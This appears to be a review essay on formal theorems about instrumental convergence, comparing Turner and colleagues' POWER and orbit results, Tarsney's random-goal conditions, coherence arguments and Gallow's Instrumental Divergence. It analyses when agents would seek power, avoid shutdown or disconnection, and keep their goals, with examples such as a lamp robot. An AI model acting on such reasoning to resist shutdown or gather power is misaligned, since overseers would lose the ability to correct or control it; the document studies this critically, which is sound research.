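5. Swapping again restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions can't end up with the same partner. The orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as reward functions that favour left.

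A reward function that favours right doesn't always have a partner that favours left. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L2 has 0.9 and every other state has 0. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes right and stays at R2. After the swap, L2 has 1 and R2 has 0.9, but the agent still does better on the right because it can visit L2 only every other step. Some orbits therefore contain more reward functions that favour right than ones that favour left.

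The propositions apply to any reward function, but only in environments where the copy is exact. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the environment with the fork, because B and C are one step further away than A. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are hard to satisfy, and they add two results (Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14) that place weaker requirements on the environment but apply only to agents that maximize their long-run average reward.

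### How large a majority

Here "most" means that at least as many reward functions favor the side with more options as favor the other side, so a tie is enough. Take the eight reward functions in the eight-state example that each give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going left is best for the three that put the reward on the left, and going right is best for the three that put it on the right. If the reward is at the terminal state, neither left nor right is optimal. If it is at the start, to which the agent can't return, every direction is equally good. The resulting three-to-three tie satisfies the definition, although neither side has a majority.

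Turner and colleagues express the result as "at least half", but this counts ties in favour of the larger side. In the orbit just described, right and left are each at least as good as the other for five of the eight reward functions. For continuous IID distributions with a limited range, they prove that right is strictly more likely to be optimal than left whenever 0 < γ < 1.

These results don't combine as easily as ordinary inequalities. In the example, L1 has at least as much POWER as the terminal state for most distributions, and R1 has at least as much as L1 for most distributions. It doesn't follow that both hold together for most distributions, because each may hold for a different half of an orbit. Turner and colleagues point this out in a footnote.

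They also asked whether a million ways of matching reward functions would guarantee a larger majority than one way. Turner later answered yes in the post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, and Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version. If the larger set of options contains *n* separate copies of the smaller set, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

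The six-row table shows how the proof works for *n* = 2. Swapping A with B or A with C turns the first row into the third or sixth, and the second row into the fifth or fourth. Each reward function that favours left therefore has two partners that favour right, and no partner appears twice, so if two functions favour left, at least four must favour right.

In the eight-state example, an agent that maximizes its average reward can stay forever at L1, R1 or R2 instead of the terminal state. That makes three copies of the terminal state, so avoiding it is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. The 2021 paper guaranteed only half. The new figure still includes ties. In the orbit with a single rewarded state, avoiding the terminal state is strictly better for only half of the reward functions (four of eight). Entering it is strictly better for one, which gives a ratio of four to one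 when ties are excluded. The other three are ties because they reward a state where the agent can't stay.

With *n* copies, the guaranteed share is *n*/(*n* + 1), the same as for a choice among *n* outcomes under an exchangeable measure. The theorem covers more cases, since the options can be whole sets of visit distributions, with any probabilities the environment involves. But its bound can be slightly lower than the true one. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* considers a case where dying leads to a choice of 2 final states and living to a choice of 51. Only 25 separate copies of a pair fit into 51, so the theorem guarantees 25/26, or about 96.2%. Turner conjectured that the true bound is 51/53, which is slightly higher. If the agent can reach each final state with certainty and all 53 have different rewards, 51/53 is exact, because the highest reward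 is equally likely to be in any of the 53 states.

These shares also depend on how the model divides the world into states. If we split every final state into two, the ratio of options stays the same. But a commenter on the post points out, and Turner agrees, that if we model one part of the world in more detail than another, the detailed part will seem to offer more options. A robot's designers might describe its working life with thousands of states and its shutdown with one. Part of the resulting majority of reward functions that favor staying on would then come from the designers' interest in what the robot does while it is on.

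### Equal counting within an orbit

The method avoids one of the choices that a measure over goals requires, which is how much weight to give one orbit compared with another, because the result holds in every orbit. An exchangeable measure gives every member of an orbit the same weight. So if an environment satisfies Proposition 6.9, every exchangeable measure gives at least as much weight to the reward functions that favour right as to those that favour left, however it divides its weight among the orbits. This improves on a theorem about one distribution, since the conclusion holds for other IID distributions as well as for uniform rewards.

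Counting rearrangements still requires a choice of weights within an orbit. The definition of "most" counts each rearrangement once, but Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In their discussion, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. They add that we do have prior information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking, which may be true but isn't shown by the count.

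Suppose a cleaning robot can leave a room in one of four conditions, depending on whether the floor is clean and whether the windows are clean. One option leads only to the condition where both are clean. The other lets the robot choose among the remaining three. If the four conditions have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are 24 rearrangements, and in 18 of them the highest-valued condition is among those three.

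Suppose the developers award a fixed positive number of points for a clean floor and another for clean windows. Only two of the 24 rearrangements have this form. One gives 1 point for the floor and 2 for the windows, and the other does the reverse. Both give the top value of 3 to the room where everything is clean. Both therefore favour the single outcome, so the majority of 18 to 6 in the full orbit can't be used to predict what these developers' robot will do.

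Developers often specify rewards in terms of such features. A rearranged reward function may no longer correspond to any combination of the features, and there may be no practical way to express it. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* lists this as a limitation. Turner and Tadepalli say that typical reward functions, which assign an unrelated number to every observation, would look like random noise to a human. In a large environment, nearly all rearrangements of a sensible reward function look like this.

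The same limitation applies to measures based on simplicity. The orbit of such a measure is the set of versions produced by rearranging the states. At least half of those versions make right at least as likely to be optimal as left, but the original measure may not be one of them.

Turner's own claims have varied in strength. In the discussion under the post on larger majorities, Turner claims only that the vast majority of variants of every objective make power-seeking optimal in the situations the post covers, and makes no claim about which variants people are likely to specify. Turner makes a stronger claim in the abstract of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both papers. It says that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most of the goals it could have are at odds with human ones. That probability would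 follow from the count only if the agent's goal were about equally likely to be any member of its orbit. In 2023, Turner added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real-world policies are not optimal.

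## What follows from ignorance of the goal

A count of rearrangements becomes a prediction only once someone assigns them probabilities. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* starts with the probabilities. Tarsney imagines an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals except that it has some, then works out what this observer can predict using only assumptions that ignorance seems to justify. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025) listed the paper as under review in August.

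The agents in the paper face decision trees made up of choices and chance events. Each path through a tree ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The agents care only about these outcomes, whereas the agents in Turner and colleagues' work collect a reward at every step.

### Three conditions on a random goal

Tarsney calls a utility function *randomly generated* if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

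- It is *symmetric*, or exchangeable: swapping utilities between outcomes changes no probabilities.
- It is *regular*. With three outcomes, each utility function is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and a regular distribution gives a positive probability to every part of the cube that has any volume. The observer doesn't rule out any such region of goals.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

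The three conditions don't require the utilities to be independent or evenly spread. For example, one distribution that meets them puts 99% of its weight on goals with a single prized outcome and the other 1% on IID uniform goals. Another puts the 99% on goals with a single bad outcome instead. A prediction follows from the conditions alone only if it holds for both distributions.

Symmetry is the most questionable of the three. It is the principle of indifference applied to outcomes, and it depends on how finely the observer divides them.

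Thorstad doesn't discuss Tarsney's paper, but one of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues also applies to symmetry. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who mildly enjoys robbery and thinks helping is terrible. Thorstad denies that a person with the first set of values could easily have had the second. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements of the values rank a crime highest, but this doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one.

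A symmetric distribution treats the two sets of values as equally likely. Thorstad's objection doesn't refute the theorems, since Tarsney says the paper gives no argument for regarding the goals of actual AI systems as close to random. But someone who knows how developers trained a system may have good reason to reject symmetry, in which case they can't use the theorems that assume it.

### Three grades of convergence

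A *random agent* is an expected utility maximizer with a randomly generated utility function. The agent is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximizing expected utility. If two options are equally good, it tosses a coin.

Suppose this agent has to choose between two situations, and we have some way of ranking situations, such as by how much money the agent has in them. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence:

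- The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one.
- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

In each case, the claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Strict convergence means that the probability is above 50%, by any amount.

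### Power as a region of lotteries

Tarsney understands power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. Each strategy available to an agent gives each outcome some probability, and this list of probabilities is called a *lottery*. The more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has, though "more" can be defined in several ways.

With three outcomes, we can draw every possible lottery as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one outcome is certain. In the centre, all three are equally likely. For the wedding guest, the corners are arriving on time, arriving late and missing the wedding. If she takes the train, she will either arrive on time or miss the wedding, so the train is a point on the edge between those two corners. If she drives, she will arrive either on time or late, so the car is a point on the edge between those two. If she can take either, she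 can also toss a coin to decide, which puts her halfway between the two points. Because agents can randomize like this, the available lotteries always form a region without holes or dents.

If we raise each corner of the triangle to a height equal to the utility of its outcome, the triangle tilts, and the height of any other point is the expected utility of the lottery it represents. Choosing a goal at random therefore means tilting the triangle at random. The agent chooses the highest point in its region, and the height of that point is the situation's value to the agent.

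### Inclusion and interiority

The simplest way for one situation to give an agent more power than another is *inclusion*, where its region contains all of the other's region and more. Inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The highest point of the larger region can't be lower than that of the smaller one. For some tilts it is higher, and regularity guarantees that these tilts have a positive probability. For all other tilts the two situations are equally good, so the agent tosses a coin. If the larger region is better with probability *p*, the agent chooses it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, which is more than half.

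Suppose the guest has a train ticket and can also fill her car's tank for free. If her three utilities are IID uniform and can come in any order, there is a 50% chance that she prefers the car. Otherwise the full tank is no use to her, and she tosses a coin to decide whether to fill it. She therefore fills the tank with probability 75%. A third of this comes from the coin toss and disappears if the fuel costs anything. In other cases, *p* can be very close to zero, and then nearly all of the majority depends on how the agent breaks ties.

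*Interiority* is stricter, because it requires the smaller region to lie inside the larger one without touching its boundary, so that the larger region extends beyond it in every direction. For example, an agent with a 1/3 chance of each of three outcomes might get enough money to raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2.

Interiority is absolutely convergent. Unless the triangle is level, a short step uphill from the highest point of the smaller region leads to a higher point that is still in the larger region. The triangle is level only if all outcomes have the same utility, which has probability zero under the third condition.

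The proof of inclusion assumes only regularity, and the proof of interiority assumes only non-uniformity, so neither uses symmetry. Someone who gives more weight to simple goals can therefore still use the interiority result, as long as they exclude goals that value every outcome equally.

Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary. But unlike the definition of power that Gallow dismissed as trivial, they don't mention the agent's goals, so an observer can compare two regions without knowing what the agent wants. Gallow also points out that a longer menu takes more effort to choose from and can make other people resentful. Tarsney's framework can account for the resentment, because other people's reactions affect which lotteries are available, but it doesn't include the effort of choosing.

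Tarsney suggests that these two kinds of power cover several of the usual convergent subgoals:

- *Survival.* An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery is left. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority.
- *Information.* The wedding guest can check the traffic report and then ignore it, so she keeps every lottery she had before and may gain others. This is closely related to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, according to which free information never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off on average.
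- *Resources.* If money, energy and computing power make an agent better at pursuing any end whatsoever, they give it more power by interiority. Tarsney admits that this involves quite a bit of idealization.

The argument about survival works only if the outcomes don't include whether the agent is still running. Suppose one outcome is that the chess robot plays another game. Switching the robot off for good gives this outcome a probability of zero, which puts the lottery on the edge of the triangle, where no region can surround it. If another outcome is that the robot is off, staying on and doing nothing gives a different lottery from being off, so inclusion fails too.

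Inclusion and interiority also seldom apply exactly, because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities that the alternative would leave open. Tarsney replies that Good's theorem is still informative even though it assumes free information, and information is almost never free.

### Relabelled copies

The next two definitions compare regions after relabelling the outcomes. One situation gives more power than another by *permuted inclusion* if its region contains a relabelled copy of the other's region and something more. This is close to the condition Turner and colleagues use for orbits.

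Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a region to its relabelled copy as the copy to the region, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent, as Tarsney shows with a choice between going up, which leads to a single lottery, and going down, which leads to a choice between two:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
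|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping A and B turns the lottery for up into the first option for down, so going down gives the agent a copy of that lottery and another option. But C has the same probability in all three rows, so the agent only has to compare A with B. If it prefers A, it goes up. If it prefers B, it goes down and takes the second option. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't produce a majority for going down.

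Most agents do prefer a choice between two certain outcomes to a single third outcome, because each new outcome is the favourite of some agents who would otherwise have chosen the single one. Here, only agents who would go down anyway want the second option. In the triangle, all three lotteries lie on a straight line with up at one end, so the second option only extends that line.

*Permuted interiority* requires the larger region to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one with room on every side. To get an example, replace the second option for down with some leeway: the agent can take the first option and then move up to 0.05 of probability from any outcome to any other. The expected utilities for four possible goals are:

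| Utilities of A, B and C | Up | Down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.383 | Up |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.333 | 0.55 | Down |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.8 | 0.833 | Down |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.783 | 0.85 | Down |

Swapping the utilities of A and B turns the first goal into the second and the third into the fourth. By symmetry, the two goals in a pair are equally likely. They can't both favour up, because going down includes a copy of the lottery for up. But they can both favour down, as the last two rows do. These agents nearly don't care whether they get A or B, so being able to avoid C matters more to them. Regularity gives pairs of this kind a positive probability, so a random agent is more likely to go down than up. Permuted interiority is therefore strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent with the first goal goes up. (Tarsney's own example for this last point compares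 a choice between two certain outcomes with an even gamble on two others. It doesn't quite fit the definition, because mixtures of two outcomes form a line, and a line has no interior.)

| Kind of power | What the larger region contains | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The smaller region | Strict |
| Interiority | The smaller region, with room on every side | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the smaller region | Weak |
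| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room on every side | Strict |

### Why no complete ranking works

All four definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition can both rank every pair and predict what a random agent will choose.

Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent can choose between two situations. In one, it can *rule out* any one outcome, and the other nine then have a probability of 1/9 each. In the other, it can *boost* any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, while the other nine have 1/12 each. Which situation is better depends on the goal:

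| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes but one have utility 1, and the other has 0 | 1 | 0.917 |
| One outcome has utility 1, and the others have 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

An agent with the first goal rules out the one bad outcome and is certain to be satisfied. If it boosts a good outcome instead, the bad one still has a 1/12 chance of happening. An agent with the second goal has a 1/9 chance of getting its prize if it rules out another outcome, and a 1/4 chance if it boosts the prize.

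If a distribution puts 99% of its weight on goals with a single bad outcome, at least 99% of agents drawn at random from it choose to rule out an outcome. If it instead puts 99% on goals with a single prized outcome, at least 99% choose to boost one. Both distributions meet Tarsney's conditions. A complete ranking would have to put one of the two situations at least as high as the other, but nearly all agents from one of these distributions would choose the other situation, whichever it was.

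Tarsney considers one natural candidate for a complete ranking. It takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes as a whole, then averages these probabilities over all possible sets. In the example, boosting scores about 0.583 and ruling out scores about 0.555, so the measure ranks boosting higher. This is the wrong prediction for nearly all agents that have a single outcome to avoid. Turner and colleagues' POWER also gives every situation a number, but someone must first supply a distribution of goals.

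An observer who has a distribution can answer the question. If the ten utilities are IID uniform, boosting is better for about 89% of goals. Tarsney leaves calculations of this kind to future research and says the challenge is to justify the distribution.

The example involves two extreme kinds of goal, but Tarsney describes milder versions of the same disagreement. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely. If most outcomes have similar utility for an agent, it wants control over the few that stand out. If half have utility near 0 and half near 1, it wants to be sure of getting one of the better half and cares little which one.

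The word "power" covers abilities that different agents value differently. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goals also doesn't know which of these abilities it would prefer, and can't learn this from a better definition of power.

### Agents that could gain nearly everything

This problem matters less for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, its region is the whole triangle, or the equivalent shape for more outcomes, which contains every other region. No expected utility maximizer can do better, whether it is easy or hard to please.

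An agent is unlikely to have absolute power in practice, but nearly absolute power would give it almost the same expected utility. Suppose that in the ten-outcome example, an agent could give any one outcome a probability of 99%, with the other 1% spread evenly over the rest. An agent with a single prized outcome would have an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 0.25 from boosting, so it might give up a lot or take considerable risks to gain that power. An agent with a single bad outcome would have about 0.999, which is more than the 0.917 it gets from boosting but slightly less than the 1 it gets by ruling the bad outcome out.

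An agent like this has almost nothing to gain from more power. Tarsney allows for such cases, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. Tarsney also says that the probability of choosing one situation over another changes continuously with the available lotteries, but this isn't true where agents are indifferent. For example, the agent with a single bad outcome tosses a coin between absolute power and ruling that outcome out, but if its power would be even slightly less than absolute, it always rules the outcome out.

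The prediction also depends on how likely the agent is to succeed in gaining power. If the attempt can fail, the lotteries available to an agent that tries include the results of failure, so its region no longer reaches the corners of the triangle. The region is still almost the whole triangle if the chance of failure is small, but if the chance is large, it may not contain the region the agent would have had by not trying.

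Tarsney therefore expects the results to imply relatively little about AI agents in a world like the present one, where many agents constrain each other. Even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power. Pursuing power is usually risky, and it closes off other things that someone might want. A politician who wins high office can influence many outcomes that a private citizen can't, but gives up a quiet private life, so neither can reach every outcome that the other can.

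An agent that seeks power in Tarsney's sense doesn't necessarily take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Thorstad makes the related point that the theorems of Turner and colleagues are also compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to save the whales. However, Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the conditions for this to future work.

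The theorems also assume that an agent cares about its actions only for their outcomes. If an agent might instead dislike seeking power in itself, nobody could be certain that it would choose even a situation that is better by interiority. Tarsney suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

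## Goals about outcomes and goals about whole histories

The agents in Tarsney's theorems care only about outcomes, and those in Turner and colleagues' theorems care only about states. But a goal can also be about how an agent reaches an outcome or state. One hiker may want to be at the top of a mountain, while another wants to climb it on foot by the north ridge. A helicopter ride to the top would satisfy only the first hiker.

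A *state-based goal* values the states or outcomes an agent reaches. A *history-based goal* may value every detail of the path. Some history-based goals are about *observation histories*, the complete sequences of what the agent observes. Others are about *action-observation histories*, which also include every action the agent takes. The share of goals that favour staying on can range from nearly all to only half, depending on which of these details a goal may take into account.

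### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

People who expect advanced AI systems to pursue convergent subgoals often argue from *coherence*. An agent's preferences between lotteries are coherent if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
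- *Independence*: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with coherent preferences chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that highly optimized agents will look coherent to us, because incoherent agents lose things they value in ways they could easily avoid. In one of his examples, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, so it ends up where it started with $150 less.

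The trip is a mistake if the agent cares only about its money and which city it is in, but not if it wanted a round trip. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, uses a general version of this point that applies to any behaviour, such as that of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. A utility function can assign 1 to every action-observation history in which the robot always does exactly what it would in fact do in that situation, and 0 to every other history. The twitching robot is certain to get 1, so no other behaviour could do better.

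If an agent's utility function can be about action-observation histories, knowing only that it maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. In particular, we can't infer that it will gather resources or avoid being switched off.

One response is to allow only state-based goals. Ngo (2019) points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that no coherence theorem requires this restriction, and that it would exclude some ordinary goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether you have succeeded, since records of earlier readers could be lost or false. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

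Even if the traveller has state-based goals, it isn't clearly incoherent. As Ngo notes, the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because it is older and has new memories. An observer who calls the trip incoherent has to assume that these differences don't matter to the agent, and the axioms don't specify which differences matter. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's definitions of coherence over time, but still stood by its general argument.

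### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence arguments can still be predictive, because they can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace also argues that an agent's actual preferences may conflict even though an observer can always invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

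Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer could say that both couples want to be parked, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

The same could happen inside an AI system. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Its developers may also want to correct it, and it may lose out to more coherent systems.

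Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with goals similar to its old ones but less conflicted. Suppose an agent is indifferent about whether to buy a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of purchases. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively. Grace thinks few such corrections would turn an agent into something like the twitching robot.

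This reply is plausible and gives a reason to put more weight on ordinary goals, but it relies on assumptions about where AI systems start and how they change. Grace assumes that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about fairly normal things, such as money, points and clicks. Coherence alone isn't enough, because an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays is perfectly coherent and, as Grace says, faces no pressure from within to change. Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

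### What a goal can distinguish

Turner has worked out how the counts depend on what the goals are about. In Turner's example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image and changes one pixel at each step. Changing one particular pixel first "kills" the agent, and its actions then no longer affect what it sees.

In a simpler example, a robot has two keys, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it green. At the start, the robot either lets someone disconnect the keys permanently or prevents it. It then presses one key at each of the next ten steps. If the keys are disconnected, the robot can still press them, but the lamp stays dark. Disconnection represents shutdown, and keeping the keys connected represents survival.

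| What the goal values | Options if connected | Options if disconnected | Share of goals that favour staying connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the lamp | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The action-observation history | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

The shares assume IID values with no ties, so each available option is equally likely to be the best. In the first row, the robot's reward at each step depends only on whether the lamp is red, green or dark. If it stays connected, it does best by keeping the lamp at whichever colour has the higher reward. It therefore lets someone disconnect the keys only if darkness has the highest reward of the three.

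In the second row, the goal gives a separate value to every sequence of colours. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sequences of red and green, but only one sequence of ten dark steps. Staying connected is therefore best for about 99.9% of goals.

In the third row, the goal also depends on which keys the robot presses. Pressing red ten times on a dead keyboard now counts as a different history from pressing green ten times, so disconnection also leads to 1,024 histories. The best of the 2,048 histories is equally likely to occur with or without disconnection.

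Turner's conclusions follow the same pattern. Convergence is moderate for state-based goals, strong for goals about observation histories and absent for goals about action-observation histories. An agent with a random goal of the last kind would probably appear to twitch at random. Turner also notes that the distinction between the two kinds of history depends on what an agent can observe. If the lamp robot can see which keys it presses, its observation histories include its actions, and the share falls from 1,024/1,025 to one half.

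The share is one half because the robot can choose among the histories that follow disconnection. Suppose instead that those histories differ only in something it can't control, such as the weather, and that all 1,024 are equally likely. Disconnection is then worth the average of 1,024 values, while staying connected is worth the highest of another 1,024. If the values are IID uniform, nearly every goal favours staying connected. If each goal values only a single history, the share is still one half, because disconnecting gives the robot a small chance of reaching that history whenever it is one that follows disconnection. So a more detailed description of what follows shutdown doesn't always remove the majority of goals that favour survival.

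Turner extends these counts to coherent preference orderings. Each coherent ordering corresponds to one utility function, apart from changes of scale that don't affect choices. Rearranging the outcomes in the ordering rearranges the utilities in the same way, so counting orderings gives the same shares as counting utility functions. If at least two thirds of the rearrangements of every utility function favour an option, so do at least two thirds of the rearrangements of every coherent ordering.

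Turner therefore thinks that coherence can be evidence about what an agent will do, provided we know what its preferences are about. If we know that the lamp robot has coherent preferences about sequences of colours, and we treat all rearrangements as equally likely, we should expect it to keep its keys connected. If its preferences are about action-observation histories, their coherence gives us no reason to expect this. This agrees with Shah's argument but also shows that the argument depends on which goals are allowed.

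### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) allows an agent to care about anything. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each of finitely many *worlds*, or complete ways things might turn out.

Gallow calls a decision a *small world* decision if at least one world could result from either of two acts. In a *grand world* decision this never happens, because each world includes enough information to tell which act Sia chose. The wedding guest's decision was a small world decision, because taking the train and taking the car could both result in the same world, the one where she arrives on time. It becomes a grand world decision if arriving on time by train and arriving on time by car count as different worlds, which she may value differently.

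The distinction affects which acts can be best. Suppose Sia can bring about any world for certain, or choose a gamble that might lead to any of them. In a small world decision, the gamble can't be better than every certain act, because one of those acts is sure to bring about a world she likes best. In a grand world decision, the gamble can be best, because Sia might like not knowing what will happen. Gallow proves in Proposition 2 that for any act in a grand world decision, infinitely many desires make it better than every alternative. To prove this, Gallow gives one value to all worlds in which Sia performs the act and a lower value to all others, much as Shah does for the twitching robot.

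Gallow prefers grand worlds because real decisions are grand world decisions. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, she might mind taking a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. That is a good reason to include the delay caused by the break. But if her goal depends only on how many digits are calculated by a certain date, the delay already matters, even if she doesn't value any act for its own sake.

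To make Sia's desires random, Gallow sets three main conditions:

1. Every world has the same expected value.
2. The value of each world is as likely to be a given amount above this expected value as the same amount below it.
3. Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

A further, technical condition rules out ties between acts with different expected consequences. Values drawn IID from a uniform or normal distribution meet all the conditions, but goals with a single prized outcome don't, because if we learn that one world has the prize, we know that the others don't.

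The third condition treats even nearly identical worlds as unrelated, which is harder to accept for grand worlds than for small ones. Suppose Sia can cure a disease by pressing either of two buttons. It is reasonable to allow that an agent might care which button it presses, but much more questionable to expect it to care as much about the button as about the cure.

### Propositions 3 to 5

If Sia's desires are random, then for any two acts, she is just as likely to prefer the first as the second (Proposition 3). This holds in small and grand worlds and for any probabilities.

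Gallow's proof uses characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but the reason for the result is simple. Suppose we reflect every value in a set of desires around the common average, so that a value 3 above the average becomes 3 below it. If Sia preferred the first act under the original desires, she prefers the second under the reflected ones. The conditions on random desires make both sets equally likely, so Sia is as likely to prefer one act as the other.

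The even odds depend on including the mirror images. Suppose Sia must choose between a certain outcome and an even gamble on two others. If values are IID uniform, half of all desires favour the gamble. If each desire instead prizes a single outcome, two thirds favour the gamble, because the prize is more likely to be one of the gamble's two outcomes. If each desire has a single bad outcome, one third favour the gamble.

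*Proposition 4* is about which of several acts is best. It assumes IID normal values and a grand world decision. The more an act leaves to chance, the less likely it is to be the best. To measure how little an act leaves to chance, Gallow uses the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that it gives to the worlds. Suppose Sia has three acts:

| Act | Measure | Chance of being the best |
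|---|---|---|
| Leads to one world for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Leads to either of two worlds, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Leads to any of four worlds, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

These percentages match those in Gallow's own illustration. The expected utility of the last act is an average of four independent values, which tend to cancel out, so it is usually close to the middle. The certain act leads to a single world, whose value is more often very high or very low. The certain act is therefore the most likely of the three to be best, and also the most likely to be worst. In a comparison of any two acts, each is still equally likely to be better.

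According to Proposition 5, each act in a grand world decision with *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. By Proposition 3, an act beats any one rival half of the time. If it has beaten some of its rivals, its expected utility is probably high, so it is at least as likely as before to beat the next one. Its chance of beating all *n* − 1 rivals is therefore at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With 11 acts, this minimum is below 0.1%, so the result is not very informative about decisions with many options.

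### Choices that unfold over time

Many convergent subgoals are useful because they help with later choices. To cover these, Gallow considers *contingency plans*, which specify what Sia will do in every situation she might reach. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later do better to change course. An agent that can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves the same way. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and takes this into account now.

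A resolute agent makes a single choice among plans, so Propositions 3 to 5 apply to plans as well as acts. Gallow finds three biases in all.

The first bias, towards leaving less to chance, comes from Proposition 4. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or technology should generally leave less to chance. If Sia improved her own mind, she might even leave more to chance, because she wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards.

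There is also a bias towards having *more choices later on*. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days. Each day she can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one, but she has to take the last prize. She has ten possible plans, each of which leads to one prize for certain, and only one takes the first day's prize. With IID values, Sia therefore waits on the first day with probability 9/10, which is *k*/(*k* + 1) with *k* = 9. A sophisticated Sia also waits unless the first prize is her favourite.

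The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. In a small world decision, she loses nothing by keeping her desires, and gains if she prefers *b*. In a grand world decision, she compares the world where she changes her desires and gets *a* with the better of the two worlds where she keeps them. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. With IID values, the probability is two thirds, since each of the three worlds is equally likely to be the best, and she keeps her desires in two of them.

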